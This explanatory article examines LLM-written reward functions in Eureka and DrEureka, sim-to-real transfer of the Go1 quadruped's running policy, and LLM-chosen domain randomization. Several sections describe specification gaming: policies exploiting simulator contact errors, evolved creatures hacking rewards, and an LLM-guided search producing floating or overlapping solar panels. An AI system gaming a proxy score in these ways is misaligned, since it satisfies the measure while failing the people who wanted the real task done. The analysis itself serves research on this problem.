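# Sim-to-real transfer as a test of whether LLM-written reward functions encode intended behaviour

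## What does moving an LLM-written reward from simulator to robot test?

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's controller in a physics simulator and then running it on the physical machine. Simulation is cheap, and modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, whereas a real robot moves in real time and can damage itself or injure someone nearby. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models (LLMs) to write the reward function, a short program that scores the robot's behaviour while it learns. Engineers usually write this program by hand. In a survey of reinforcement learning practitioners published in 2023, 92% reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal.

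When a robot trained on an LLM-written reward works outside the simulator, what the hardware trial measures determines whether we can conclude that the LLM wrote down what people wanted.

### One robot and its reward

The Unitree Go1 is a small four-legged robot with twelve joints that sells for less than 10,000 US dollars. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave it the task of running forward at 2 metres per second. The robot can go faster, but they considered this speed a fair balance between difficulty and safety. They measured its forward speed and the distance it covered on a five-metre track in the laboratory.

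The robot runs using a policy, a controller that maps sensor readings to motor commands. The Go1's policy takes as input the joint positions and velocities, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and a history of recent readings and commands. It outputs a target position for each joint, and a simpler controller converts those targets into motor torque.

Reinforcement learning produces the policy that controls the robot's gait, so no one programs the gait by hand. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning in terms of the states the robot and its surroundings can be in, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the next state after each action, and a reward that scores each step. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount on later ones. The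 simulator supplies the transition rule. It uses approximate models of joints, friction and contact to compute where every part of the body will be a moment later, given the current state and the motor commands.

The reward that GPT-4 wrote for the Go1 is a product of five terms:

$$R = e^{-|v_x - 2|}\cdot e^{-5|z - 0.34|}\cdot e^{-5\lVert g - g_0\rVert}\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{joints within limits}]\cdot e^{-0.1\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert}$$

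Here $v_x$ is forward speed, $z$ is the height of the torso in metres, $g$ is the direction of gravity as seen from the body, $g_0$ is that direction when the body is level, and $a_t$ is the current command. A level robot running at exactly 2 m/s, with its torso at 0.34 m and no jerk in its commands, earns a reward of 1 at each step. If the torso sinks by 20 cm and all else stays perfect, the reward drops to about 0.37. If any joint passes its limit, the reward drops to zero because the terms are multiplied together. The reward that human engineers wrote for the same robot is instead a weighted sum of twelve terms, including penalties on torque and collisions and a bonus for time the feet spend in the air.

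The LLM's reward uses the torso's true speed and height from the simulator's internal state, neither of which the policy receives. Only the policy is transferred to the physical Go1, which never computes the reward, so a hardware trial can test the reward only through the policy it helped produce.

### How the Eureka loop finds a reward

GPT-4 produced those five terms over multiple attempts, using a search procedure that *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had introduced the year before. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure as the loop that most later work builds on.

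The search starts with a description of the task, about a sentence long, and the source code for the simulated environment, with any existing reward code removed. A script trims the source code to the part that defines the variables the reward may use, such as joint angles or an object's position. The LLM gets general advice on writing rewards but no template or worked example for the task. It then independently writes 16 candidate reward functions. Some crash, but in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.

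Next, the procedure trains a separate policy from scratch on each working candidate. A fitness function, $F$, scores each trained policy on task performance. $F$ comes with the task. The task's designers usually write it, and the LLM plays no part in it. The procedure carries forward the candidate whose policy scores highest.

Besides that score, the LLM receives a text record of the value of every reward component and of $F$, taken at intervals while each policy trains. The record comes with a few hints, for instance that a component whose value hardly changes during training probably needs rewriting. Ma and colleagues call this "reward reflection". In one of their examples, a simulated humanoid was learning to run. The speed component rose from about 1 to above 200 over training, while the component for upright posture stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 wrote that the posture component was having little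 effect, rescaled both components and added a penalty on energy use. The best fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

The LLM writes 16 new candidates from the best previous reward and its report, and the cycle repeats. Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each for every task, for up to 400 candidate rewards per task. When they cut the report down to the fitness score alone, the average normalised score on one of their two groups of tasks fell by 28.6%.

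The Eureka paper tested its method on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which if anything worked against Eureka. But the comparison was scored by $F$, the same quantity the search had used hundreds of training runs to increase. The result is good evidence that the loop finds rewards that raise $F$, but how much else it shows depends on how good a measure $F$ is.

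### Reward, fitness and intention

Three things are easy to run together here: the reward, the fitness function and what people want the robot to do. The Go1 makes the difference plain. The fitness function that selected among its rewards adds up, over all the steps of a run,

$$e^{-(v_x - 2)^2/0.25}$$

and that is all. Torso height, tilt, smoothness and joint limits do not appear. A robot that scrapes along at 2 m/s with its torso 20 cm too low earns 0.37 per step from the reward and a full 1 from the fitness function.

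The reward includes terms for height and smoothness, but they do not improve its ranking in the search. If anything, they lower it, because, as Ma and colleagues point out, a policy can often score higher in simulation by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally. They therefore added a safety instruction to the prompt, asking for steady, smooth motion that a real robot could carry out. A reward written without this instruction produced a policy that ran at 1.83 m/s in simulation but 0.0 m/s on the real Go1.

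The intended behaviour is whatever the people setting the task would accept as the robot doing its job. It is broader than either formula because it includes requirements they never thought to write down. Someone who asks for a robot that runs "steady and safe" would probably object if it wore out its motors in a week, but neither the Go1's reward nor its fitness function has a term for wear. Some fitness functions in the Eureka tests measure even less. For a robot arm opening a cabinet, $F$ is 1 if the door has moved past a set point and 0 otherwise, so wrenching the door open scores the same as easing it open.

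Ma and colleagues acknowledge that $F$ "may not fully align with human intent", and a small study they ran supports this. A person described in plain words what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and the LLM received those comments in place of the automatic statistics. Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students, none of them involved in the research, a video of the humanoid trained on the resulting reward and one of the humanoid trained on the best reward from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the first, though it ran a little slower and so scored lower on $F$, which measured forward progress for this task. Twenty students and one task don't support much of a general claim, but the study showed without a real robot that people can prefer a policy that scores lower on $F$. Li and colleagues similarly warn that a policy can reach a high score while ignoring the instruction,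 or reach the goal in a way nobody would accept.

### Crossing the reality gap

A policy that does well in simulation must still work under real physics, which the simulator models imperfectly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reality gap" for the differences between simulated and real environments in dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. For example, a real battery's voltage drops under load, so the motors deliver less torque than they do in simulation. Feet and floors also deform and slip in ways that simplified contact models leave out. Training can even lead to simulator exploitation, in which a policy scores well through behaviour that works only because the simulated physics is wrong.

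The usual test is zero-shot transfer, in which the policy runs on the robot with no training beyond what it received in the simulator. To make transfer more likely to succeed, engineers use domain randomization (DR), which draws friction, motor strength and other physical parameters from ranges during training. The policy learns to cope with varied physics, so it may tolerate the real values. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a policy can transfer despite a remaining reality gap, provided it is robust to the differences.

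DrEureka hands the choice of ranges to the LLM as well, within bounds set by where an initial policy still succeeds in simulation (the reward-aware physics prior, or RAPP). Ma and colleagues state the whole problem formally. Let $M$ be the simulator and $M^*$ the real world. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a distribution over transition rules, that is, over versions of the physics, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the learning algorithm, which returns a policy. The aim is to choose $R$ and $\mathcal{T}$ so as to solve

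$$\max_{\mathcal{T},\,R}\; F_{M^*}\big(\mathcal{A}(M, \mathcal{T}, R)\big)$$

The policy learns only in the simulator $M$, but the goal is high fitness in the real world, $M^*$. Eureka maximised fitness in $M$, which amounts to assuming that the two are the same. DrEureka's problem statement drops that assumption, but its search has no access to $M^*$ either. It still picks the reward by fitness in the simulator, and relies on the safety instruction and the randomization to make the result transfer to the real world.

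Both versions use the same $F$, which Ma and colleagues introduce as the "true task objective". For the Go1, that objective is speed. An algorithm that solved the problem perfectly would find the policy with the highest $F$ on the real robot, which may not be the policy people would have chosen.

### Two gaps

It helps to give the intended behaviour a symbol of its own. For a policy $p$, write $U_{M^*}(p)$ for how well it does what people intended on the real robot, on the same scale as $F$. Then

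$$F_M(p) - U_{M^*}(p) = \big[F_M(p) - F_{M^*}(p)\big] + \big[F_{M^*}(p) - U_{M^*}(p)\big]$$

The equation holds by arithmetic, because the middle quantity cancels. The left side is the shortfall that ultimately matters, which is how far the robot's actual behaviour falls below the policy's fitness in simulation. The first bracket on the right is the transfer gap, the policy's fitness in simulation minus its fitness on the robot. The second is the specification gap, the fitness measured on the robot minus how well the robot does what was intended.

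Sim-to-real research uses measures similar to the first bracket. Da and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as a policy's score in the simulator minus its score in reality, and require the same metric to be applied identically in both. Aljalbout and colleagues define a "performance gap" as the absolute difference in expected reward. For an LLM-written reward, the choice of score matters because $R$ and $F$ can score the same run differently. The sign also matters, because with absolute values the two brackets would no longer add up, and a policy that did better on hardware than in simulation would look the same as one that did worse by the same amount.

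The DrEureka experiments provide a worked example if measured speed stands in for $F$. A policy trained on DrEureka's reward, without domain randomization, averaged 1.70 m/s in simulation and 1.21 m/s on the real track, a transfer gap of 0.49 m/s. Suppose people in the laboratory disliked how the robot moved and considered the run no better than a clean one at 0.80 m/s. The specification gap would then be 0.41 m/s and the total shortfall 0.90 m/s. The first two speeds were measured, but the 0.80 is invented and could not have come from the track measurements, which cover only speed and distance.

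The same holds for any hardware trial scored by $F$. The trial measures $F_{M^*}(p)$, which together with the simulator's figure gives the first bracket, the transfer gap. Even if that gap is zero, the second bracket, the specification gap, could be any size. Finding it requires measuring $U$ separately, for example by watching the robot or by checking requirements that $F$ leaves out.

When a robot trained on an LLM-written reward runs well on real ground, or falls over at the start, what does that show about whether the reward encodes the behaviour people wanted?

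## How does a policy that exploits the simulator fail on a real robot?

Ma and colleagues trained a policy with a reward function written by GPT-4. In simulation, it ran faster than the policy they were comparing it with, but when they tested it on a real Go1, the robot fell on its face at the starting line. They describe the policy's gait as one that exploits the simulation.

### Why training finds the simulator's errors

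Training strengthens whatever raises a policy's score. Because that score comes from the simulator's calculations, a robot that gains speed from a miscalculated contact force scores as high as one that gains the same speed by pushing well against the ground. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux observe in *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) that most engineers know roughly where their simulation tools go wrong and avoid relying on those parts. An optimisation algorithm has no such knowledge to steer its search away from badly modelled physics.

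A policy's fitness in simulation is its fitness on the robot plus its transfer gap. A search that maximises simulated fitness can therefore find a policy that works well on the robot or one whose score is inflated by the simulator's errors, and both can have the same simulated score. Because the search keeps only the best of many candidates, the policy it selects is likely to have a large transfer gap.

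Mouret and his co-authors measured the effect on a small four-legged robot with eight motors and a controller with two adjustable numbers. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies its best candidates and keeps the highest scorers, searched for the gait that travelled farthest in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the winning gaits averaged 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm on the robot. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 mm, so the robot must have barely moved with some of the winning gaits.

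*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that the same robot could walk much farther in reality with a gait chosen partly because it behaved similarly in simulation and on the real robot. That gait covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality. The exploiting gait went about 10 cm farther in simulation, so a search based only on simulated distance would prefer it, even though it fell about 68 cm short of the other gait in reality.

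Mouret and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the simulator's contact model, which was too crude to capture how feet slip. They also mapped distance against the two controller settings, using 5,500 trials each on the robot and in the simulator. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one, so a search in simulation could easily lead to a peak that did not exist on the robot.

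Contact is a common source of such errors because it is hard to compute quickly. Materials deform under load, friction changes with sliding speed, and a foot can stick, slip and lift off within a single stride. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators usually approximate contact with single contact points, simplified friction or virtual springs and dampers, which can generate forces with no physical counterpart. For robot arms that handle objects, *ConCent* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in simulation often exploits unrealistic contact and that the resulting policies fail to transfer. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) reports a similar lesson from several real assembly tasks, though not from a controlled experiment: policies that grasped a part cleanly and inserted it directly transferred better than ones that exploited simulated contact.

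Motors are the other frequent cause of failure. In a simple simulator, a motor instantly delivers any torque the policy commands. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) reported an average torque error of 3.55 newton-metres for this simple model on a legged robot with twelve joints, compared with 0.74 for a small neural network fitted to measurements of the real motors. On data gathered while trained policies were running, the simple model's error rose to 5.74 and the network's to 0.97. The policies had evidently driven the motors into conditions that were harder to model.

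*Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes how simulator errors caused failures on the Minitaur, a four-legged robot. The first motor model let torque rise in proportion to current, but real motors saturate. A controller that worked in simulation left the real robot sinking onto its feet or unable to lift them. The original simulator also had no delay in applying commands or returning sensor readings, which made the robot easier to keep stable in simulation than on hardware. Policies trained that way often began to oscillate on the real robot, and the oscillation grew until they failed.

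Some of these errors would hurt any policy on hardware, even one that hadn't learned to exploit them. A policy exploits an error only if the error raises its simulated score and the policy depends on it. A running robot can lose that help abruptly. Tan and colleagues note that frequent changes of contact can magnify a small modelling error into a completely different outcome. If a foot that slid freely in simulation catches on a real floor, the body pitches into positions the policy never encountered in training, and the policy's next commands may make the fall worse.

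A more accurate simulator does not reliably solve the problem. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied policies trained on a neural network's predictions of a robot's next state. Singh had no robot and tested the policies in a conventional physics simulator. Policies trained on one published network walked in that simulator. Singh then fine-tuned the network into 18 copies. All 18 predicted motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. Average accuracy on recorded motion is evidently a poor guide to how a simulator behaves in the states a policy will explore. For example, the recording published with the original network contains 200 seconds of walking and no falls, so a network that learned from it alone would have little basis for predicting a fall.

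### Evolved creatures and floating solar panels

The problem is much older than LLM-written rewards. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve simulated creatures and programs. One account describes how Karl Sims evolved block-built creatures to swim in the 1990s. His simulator advanced time in small steps, using a simple method that was accurate enough for ordinary motion but built up errors when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and these errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

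Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of cells, in a simulator that saved computation by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time steps so long that the bottom cells sank into the ground before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator corrected the overlap by pushing the cells upward, and repeated pushes made the robot vibrate and drift swiftly across the floor. A real block of the same shape would presumably stay still, because a real floor wouldn't let it sink in and then push it out. To prevent this, the researchers increased damping at the ground, raised the minimum robot size and adjusted the time step.

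Sims also evolved creatures that hacked the reward without exploiting any error in the simulated physics. He rewarded average speed over the ground, and evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that scored well by falling over. A physical copy would topple in much the same way.

An LLM-guided search also produced exploits in a problem without robots. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) wanted to arrange solar panels on a flat roof to collect more energy over a day than a flat panel does. An LLM read the program that generated each design, analysed the design's performance, and wrote a modified program to try to improve it. A simulator scored each design. It divided every panel into small cells and, at six-minute intervals from sunrise to sunset, traced a line from the centre of each cell towards the sun to check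 whether another panel blocked it.

The early designs scored about four times as high as a flat panel by using unattached panels that hung in mid-air, where light could pass beneath them. The simulator computed light and shadow but did not require a structure to hold itself up. The coding agent that Brenner and colleagues used alongside the search identified the problem and proposed a check. The check starts from the panels touching the ground, follows shared corners from panel to panel, and penalises any design with panels it does not reach.

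When they ran the search again, it produced slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. This time the light calculation itself was wrong. The gaps between panels were so small that the program, with its limited numerical precision, missed solid surfaces. Light passed through one panel to the next, so several panels could collect the same sunlight without shading each other.

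Once Brenner and colleagues had closed these loopholes, the best design collected 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel and 2.9% more than a human-designed open cube with the same panel area. The comparison with the earlier factor of four is rough because the limit on panel area varied between searches, but much of the early improvement seems to have come from the exploits.

In that project, the LLM wrote the designs directly, and the exploits were in its own output. In Eureka and DrEureka, the LLM writes a reward function, and a separate learning algorithm finds the behaviour. The reward can therefore lead a policy to exploit a simulator flaw even if the LLM doesn't know about the flaw.

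### The Go1 with and without the safety instruction

Ma and colleagues' 2024 safety-instruction experiment with DrEureka, which used GPT-4, shows this happening on a real robot. They ran the reward search with two prompts. One asked only for code that would make the Go1 run forward at exactly 2 m/s. The other added the safety instruction, which among other things specified the torso height. They trained policies on the final reward from each search without domain randomization, so randomization could not account for the difference. The speeds below are means and standard deviations.

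| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real Go1 (m/s) | Loss (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safety instruction | 1.83 ± 0.05 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.83 |
| With safety instruction | 1.70 ± 0.11 | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 0.49 |

Without the instruction, the simulated robot learned to run with three of its feet and its hip dragging on the ground. On the real track, it fell on its face at the start. Ma and colleagues do not identify which part of the simulated physics made dragging so effective. The most likely cause is the way the simulator models friction and contact, because this gait depends on how the hip and feet slide along the ground. The real robot's hip may have caught on the track and stopped its body while the free leg kept pushing, which would be consistent with the fall, but this is a guess.

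Anyone watching the simulated robot could have seen it dragging itself along, but the automatic search ranked policies by speed alone. The fitness function gives a policy 0.89 per step at a constant 1.83 m/s and 0.70 per step at 1.70 m/s. If both policies had come up in the same search, the search would have kept the faster one, which cannot move on a real floor.

On the project's web page, *Language Model Guided Sim-To-Real Transfer*, the team calls the safety instruction critical for producing rewards safe enough to deploy. The size of the difference on hardware gives that claim some support, but each prompt contributed only one final reward, so the experiment compares just two reward functions. Another search with the shorter prompt might, by luck, have found a reward that produced better posture, and only repeated searches could show how often that would happen.

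### What each reward paid for

The reward that GPT-4 wrote without the instruction is a sum:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = e^{-(v_x-2)^2/2} - 0.25\,\lvert a_t-a_{t-1}\rvert - 0.25\,\lVert\omega\rVert$$

The first term rewards forward speed close to 2 m/s. The others penalize the body's rate of rotation $\omega$ and sudden changes in the motor commands $a_t$. No term depends on the torso's height or tilt.

The reward written with the instruction, $R_{\text{prod}}$, is the five-term product given earlier for the Go1, with factors for speed, torso height, orientation, joint limits and smooth commands.

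A worked example shows how differently the two formulas score the same pair of gaits. The speeds are the simulated averages from the experiment, but the posture values are illustrative because the published results do not include them. The dragging robot carries its torso at 0.20 m with an orientation error of 0.3, a tilt of about 17 degrees. The upright robot holds its torso level at exactly 0.34 m. Both keep their joints within limits and move smoothly enough for the last factor to be 1.

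| | Dragging, 1.83 m/s | Upright, 1.70 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity term of $R_{\text{sum}}$ | 0.986 | 0.956 |
| Velocity factor of $R_{\text{prod}}$ | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Height factor of $R_{\text{prod}}$ | 0.50 | 1 |
| Orientation factor of $R_{\text{prod}}$ | 0.22 | 1 |
| Total $R_{\text{prod}}$ | 0.09 | 0.74 |

On the velocity term of the sum, the dragging robot scores 0.03 higher than the upright one. The penalties could reverse that only if the dragging robot's command changes and rotation together exceeded the upright robot's by more than about 0.12. They might even favour dragging, because a body propped on the floor probably rolls and pitches less than one bouncing on four legs. Ma and colleagues observe that a general smoothing term does nothing to rule out awkward behaviour. Under the product, the upright robot's reward is about eight times the dragging robot's.

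Part of this difference comes from having posture terms, and a sum that included them could also favour the upright gait. The human-written reward for the Go1 is a sum that penalises a low torso and a tilted body. With the same illustrative numbers, its speed, height and orientation terms total about −0.003 for dragging and 0.014 for running upright, so it also ranks the gaits correctly.

Multiplication matters because in a sum, extra speed adds the same amount to the reward however the robot is standing, so enough speed can make up for bad posture, depending on the weights. If we added the velocity, height and orientation factors from the table with equal weights, the upright robot would still easily score higher. But if velocity counted for more than about 12 times as much as each posture factor, dragging would score higher again. The person or LLM writing the reward has to get those weights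 right without knowing in advance which odd gaits the simulator will allow.

Because the reward multiplies its factors, each one scales the others. The dragging robot's height and orientation factors multiply to 0.11, so even at a perfect 2 m/s it would earn only 0.11 per step, less than the 0.135 an upright robot would earn standing still. During training, the policy therefore gains little from running faster until it also lifts its body off the floor.

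Ma and colleagues considered leaving the LLM's prompt alone and adding safety terms to the finished reward by hand. They decided against it because a person would have to define each term, and a term scaled too large could make the robot so cautious that it hardly did the task. They hoped that an LLM told about safety from the start would balance the terms itself, including by combining them in ways other than addition. GPT-4 did multiply terms together. But the experiment changed both the terms and how they were combined, so it can't show how much of the improvement on hardware came from each change.

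Multiplying reward terms also has a drawback. When one factor is close to zero, improving the others barely changes the total, and a robot with a joint past its limit earns nothing, so a policy that starts out clumsy could get stuck. The Go1 avoided this in simulation. Ma and colleagues trained policies on GPT-4's product and on the human-written sum, using the same domain randomization and a fixed target speed of 2 m/s. Policies trained on the product learned faster and performed better by the end, while those trained on the sum made little progress unless the target speed rose gradually during training.

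The upright policy, trained without domain randomization, was still much slower on the real track than in the simulator, and its speed varied far more.

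## What does the language model add when it chooses the domain randomization?

In DrEureka, GPT-4 writes the reward function and then chooses the ranges for domain randomization, which set how much friction, motor strength and other physical parameters vary during training.

In symbols, training with randomization looks for the policy $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[J_R(p,\xi)\big]$$

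where $\xi$ is one set of parameter values, $\mathcal{T}$ is the distribution those values come from, and $J_R(p,\xi)$ is the total reward the policy earns under them. The reward function $R$ stays the same throughout. The ranges determine which versions of the physics count towards the average.

If friction barely varies in training, the policy can settle on a gait that depends on exactly that much grip, and a real floor will have a different amount. If friction varies enormously, a single policy has to handle both near-ice and extremely grippy floors. It may fail to learn a gait that works on both in the time available, or it may learn one that pushes hard on every surface. Engineers usually find workable ranges by trial and error. DrEureka instead sweeps the simulator to set outer limits, then prompts GPT-4 to choose ranges inside them.

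### How RAPP sets the limits

The sweep is the reward-aware physics prior, RAPP. It uses the initial policy, $p_0$, which the training algorithm produced from GPT-4's reward without any randomization. For each physical parameter, RAPP does the following:

1. It leaves every other parameter at the simulator's default.
2. It sets the chosen parameter to a series of test values spread over a broad search range.
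3. It runs $p_0$ at each value, with no retraining, and checks whether the run meets a success criterion.
4. It records the smallest and largest values at which $p_0$ succeeded.

For parameter $k$ with test values $S_k$, the limits are

$$\ell_k=\min\{r\in S_k : p_0 \text{ succeeds at } \xi_k=r\},\qquad h_k=\max\{r\in S_k : p_0 \text{ succeeds at } \xi_k=r\}$$

The sweep takes little time because it involves no training and the runs can go in parallel. It also requires little expertise to set up. Ma and colleagues gave each of the Go1's thirteen parameters one of four general-purpose search ranges. The table shows those ranges, the limits RAPP found, and one of the configurations GPT-4 then wrote. The last column gives the width of GPT-4's range as a share of RAPP's.

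| Parameter | Search range | RAPP limits | GPT-4's range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5.0 | 45% |
| Restitution (bounciness) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 | 40% |
| Shift in centre of mass | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 | 50% |
| Motor strength, as a factor | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 | 67% |
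| Proportional gain, as a factor | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.5 | 50% |
| Derivative gain, as a factor | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.5 | 50% |
| Joint stiffness | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 60% |
| Joint damping | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 60% |
| Joint friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.005 | 50% |
| Joint armature (added inertia) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.005 | 50% |
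| Speed of random pushes | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 20% |

(The two gains set how strongly each joint's controller corrects errors in position and speed.)

RAPP's main contribution is the scale of the ranges. It narrowed the ranges for joint friction and armature a thousandfold and the range for the shift in the centre of mass a hundredfold, but left those for friction and restitution unchanged. The lower friction limit of zero is odd, because a robot can't push itself forward on a frictionless floor. The simulator may combine the robot's friction coefficient with the ground's, as physics engines commonly do, so that a zero for one still leaves some grip.

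This procedure uses no measurements from the real robot. RAPP finds the range of physics that one simulated policy tolerates, but the real Go1 could fall outside that range or differ in a way that none of the thirteen parameters describes. For example, the parameters do not include delay in sensing or actuation, although Tan and colleagues had found that delay made their Minitaur oscillate.

RAPP also misses interactions between parameters, because it changes one at a time. The initial policy could carry 5 kg with motors at normal strength, and it could run without a load on motors at half strength. It may well fail with 5 kg on half-strength motors. That combination still lies inside the limits, so a training run that uses the full ranges will sometimes sample it. The minimum and maximum also don't show failures between them. A policy that succeeded at friction values of 1 and 10 but fell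 at 4 would get the same upper limit as one that succeeded throughout.

The limits can also be too cautious, because they describe what $p_0$ tolerates without having trained for it. A policy that trains on heavier loads may learn to carry more.

The limits also depend on the reward, because the reward shaped $p_0$. A reward that produces a careful, stable gait will probably lead to wider limits than one that produces a precarious sprint. Changing the reward in DrEureka can therefore change the randomization.

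### What GPT-4 chose within the limits

The Go1 prompt describes a robot that should run at 2 m/s over varied ground, indoors and outdoors, while remaining "steady and safe". It also lists the thirteen parameters with their RAPP limits. For each parameter, GPT-4 must decide whether varying it would help and give a range with a reason. GPT-4 does this sixteen times independently, without seeing how any of the resulting policies perform.

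In the configuration shown above, GPT-4 narrowed the friction range from 0–10 to 0.5–5.0, explaining that this would cover surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt. It kept restitution in the lower half of its range because the task did not involve bouncing. It chose small changes in gravity to represent minor slopes.

These reasons are sensible, but the numbers only loosely match them. Rubber on dry concrete has a friction coefficient of around 1, so an upper limit of 5.0 is still far above the friction of most real floors. A sideways pull of 0.2 m/s² against gravity of 9.8 m/s² equals a slope of about 1.2 degrees, which is barely noticeable underfoot.

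The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation, that GPT-4 roughly halved RAPP's ranges. Seven of its thirteen ranges are exactly half as wide as RAPP's, and five of the other six are between 40% and 67% as wide. Someone who knew nothing about robots could get close to most of these numbers by halving each range and keeping the normal value inside it. The prompt encouraged narrower ranges by telling GPT-4 that they need not cover most of what RAPP allowed, and that more randomization would make the task harder to learn within a fixed computing budget. However, this is one configuration of sixteen, and Ma and colleagues describe the full set as diverse.

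### What the Go1 trials measured

Ma and colleagues then trained policies with different randomization ranges and ran them on the five-metre track. In every row below except the first, the policies trained on the same GPT-4 reward. The figures are means and standard deviations.

| Randomization | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed ranges and human-written reward | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 ± 1.57 |
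| GPT-4's ranges, best of 16 configurations | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |
| GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
| None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 ± 1.04 |
| Human-designed ranges | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 ± 0.29 |
| Full RAPP ranges | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 ± 0.58 |
| Random ranges within RAPP | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 ± 1.80 |
| GPT-4 with the generic search ranges | 0.08 ± 0.33 | 0.28 ± 1.13 |
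| GPT-4 with parameter names only | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 ± 1.25 |
| Cross-entropy search, no RAPP | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Cross-entropy search within RAPP | 1.46 ± 0.12 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |
| Bayesian optimisation within RAPP | 1.28 ± 0.62 | 4.00 ± 1.73 |

With the same reward but different domain randomization, results ranged from a robot that could not run to one that covered the whole track at 1.83 m/s. A single failed deployment is therefore weak evidence against a reward, because the reward might work with different randomization ranges.

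The table also suggests that GPT-4's reward contributed little to the speed gain over the human design. With the human-designed ranges, policies trained on GPT-4's reward averaged 1.35 m/s, compared with 1.32 m/s for policies trained on the human-written reward. The policies trained on GPT-4's reward also varied less in speed and covered more of the track, but almost all the extra speed appeared when GPT-4's ranges replaced the human ones. The experiment did not test the human reward with GPT-4's ranges, so it cannot show whether those ranges would have helped the human reward just as much.

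Even that comparison does not isolate GPT-4's judgement, because the human-designed ranges came from a codebase that did not randomize joint stiffness, damping, friction or armature. Ma and colleagues added those four parameters themselves. Some of the improvement from 1.35 to 1.66 m/s may come from randomizing more parameters, regardless of who picks the ranges.

A fairer measure of what GPT-4 adds compares the average of its sixteen configurations with the full RAPP ranges, which cover the same thirteen parameters. The full ranges resemble the older approach of automatic domain randomization, which trains on the widest ranges in which a policy still performs well. Policies trained with the full ranges ran at 1.43 m/s on the track, 0.22 m/s faster than those trained without randomization. GPT-4's narrower ranges added another 0.23 m/s, but this gain is uncertain because speeds varied widely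 with the full ranges.

Ma and colleagues also cite the poor result for random ranges as evidence that GPT-4 generates good candidates. But random ranges are a weak baseline, because a range whose ends are both drawn at random between the RAPP limits will often miss the normal value. For added mass, centre of mass, motor strength, the two gains and gravity, the chance that all six ranges include the normal value is about 1%. GPT-4's published configuration includes all six normal values, but so would the halving rule. The ablations do not test that rule on the robot, which would show how much GPT-4's physical reasoning matters.

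Ma and colleagues recorded torque at the hip joints while the policies ran on the real Go1, and found that policies trained on the full RAPP ranges used more torque than those trained on GPT-4's ranges. They say the wide ranges, especially for friction, forced the robot to over-exert itself. The Go1's fitness function measures only speed, so it would not capture this difference, even though the prompt had asked for a steady and safe robot.

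### Searching with the real robot in the loop

Two of the comparison methods adjust the ranges using results from the real robot. The cross-entropy method samples several configurations, trains and tests a policy for each, and shifts its sampling towards those that did best. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts real-world performance from the ranges, and uses it to choose the next configuration to test. Ma and colleagues gave each method sixteen configurations, the same number as GPT-4. The cross-entropy search used four rounds of four configurations each. Bayesian optimisation began with eight random configurations and chose eight more, one at a time.

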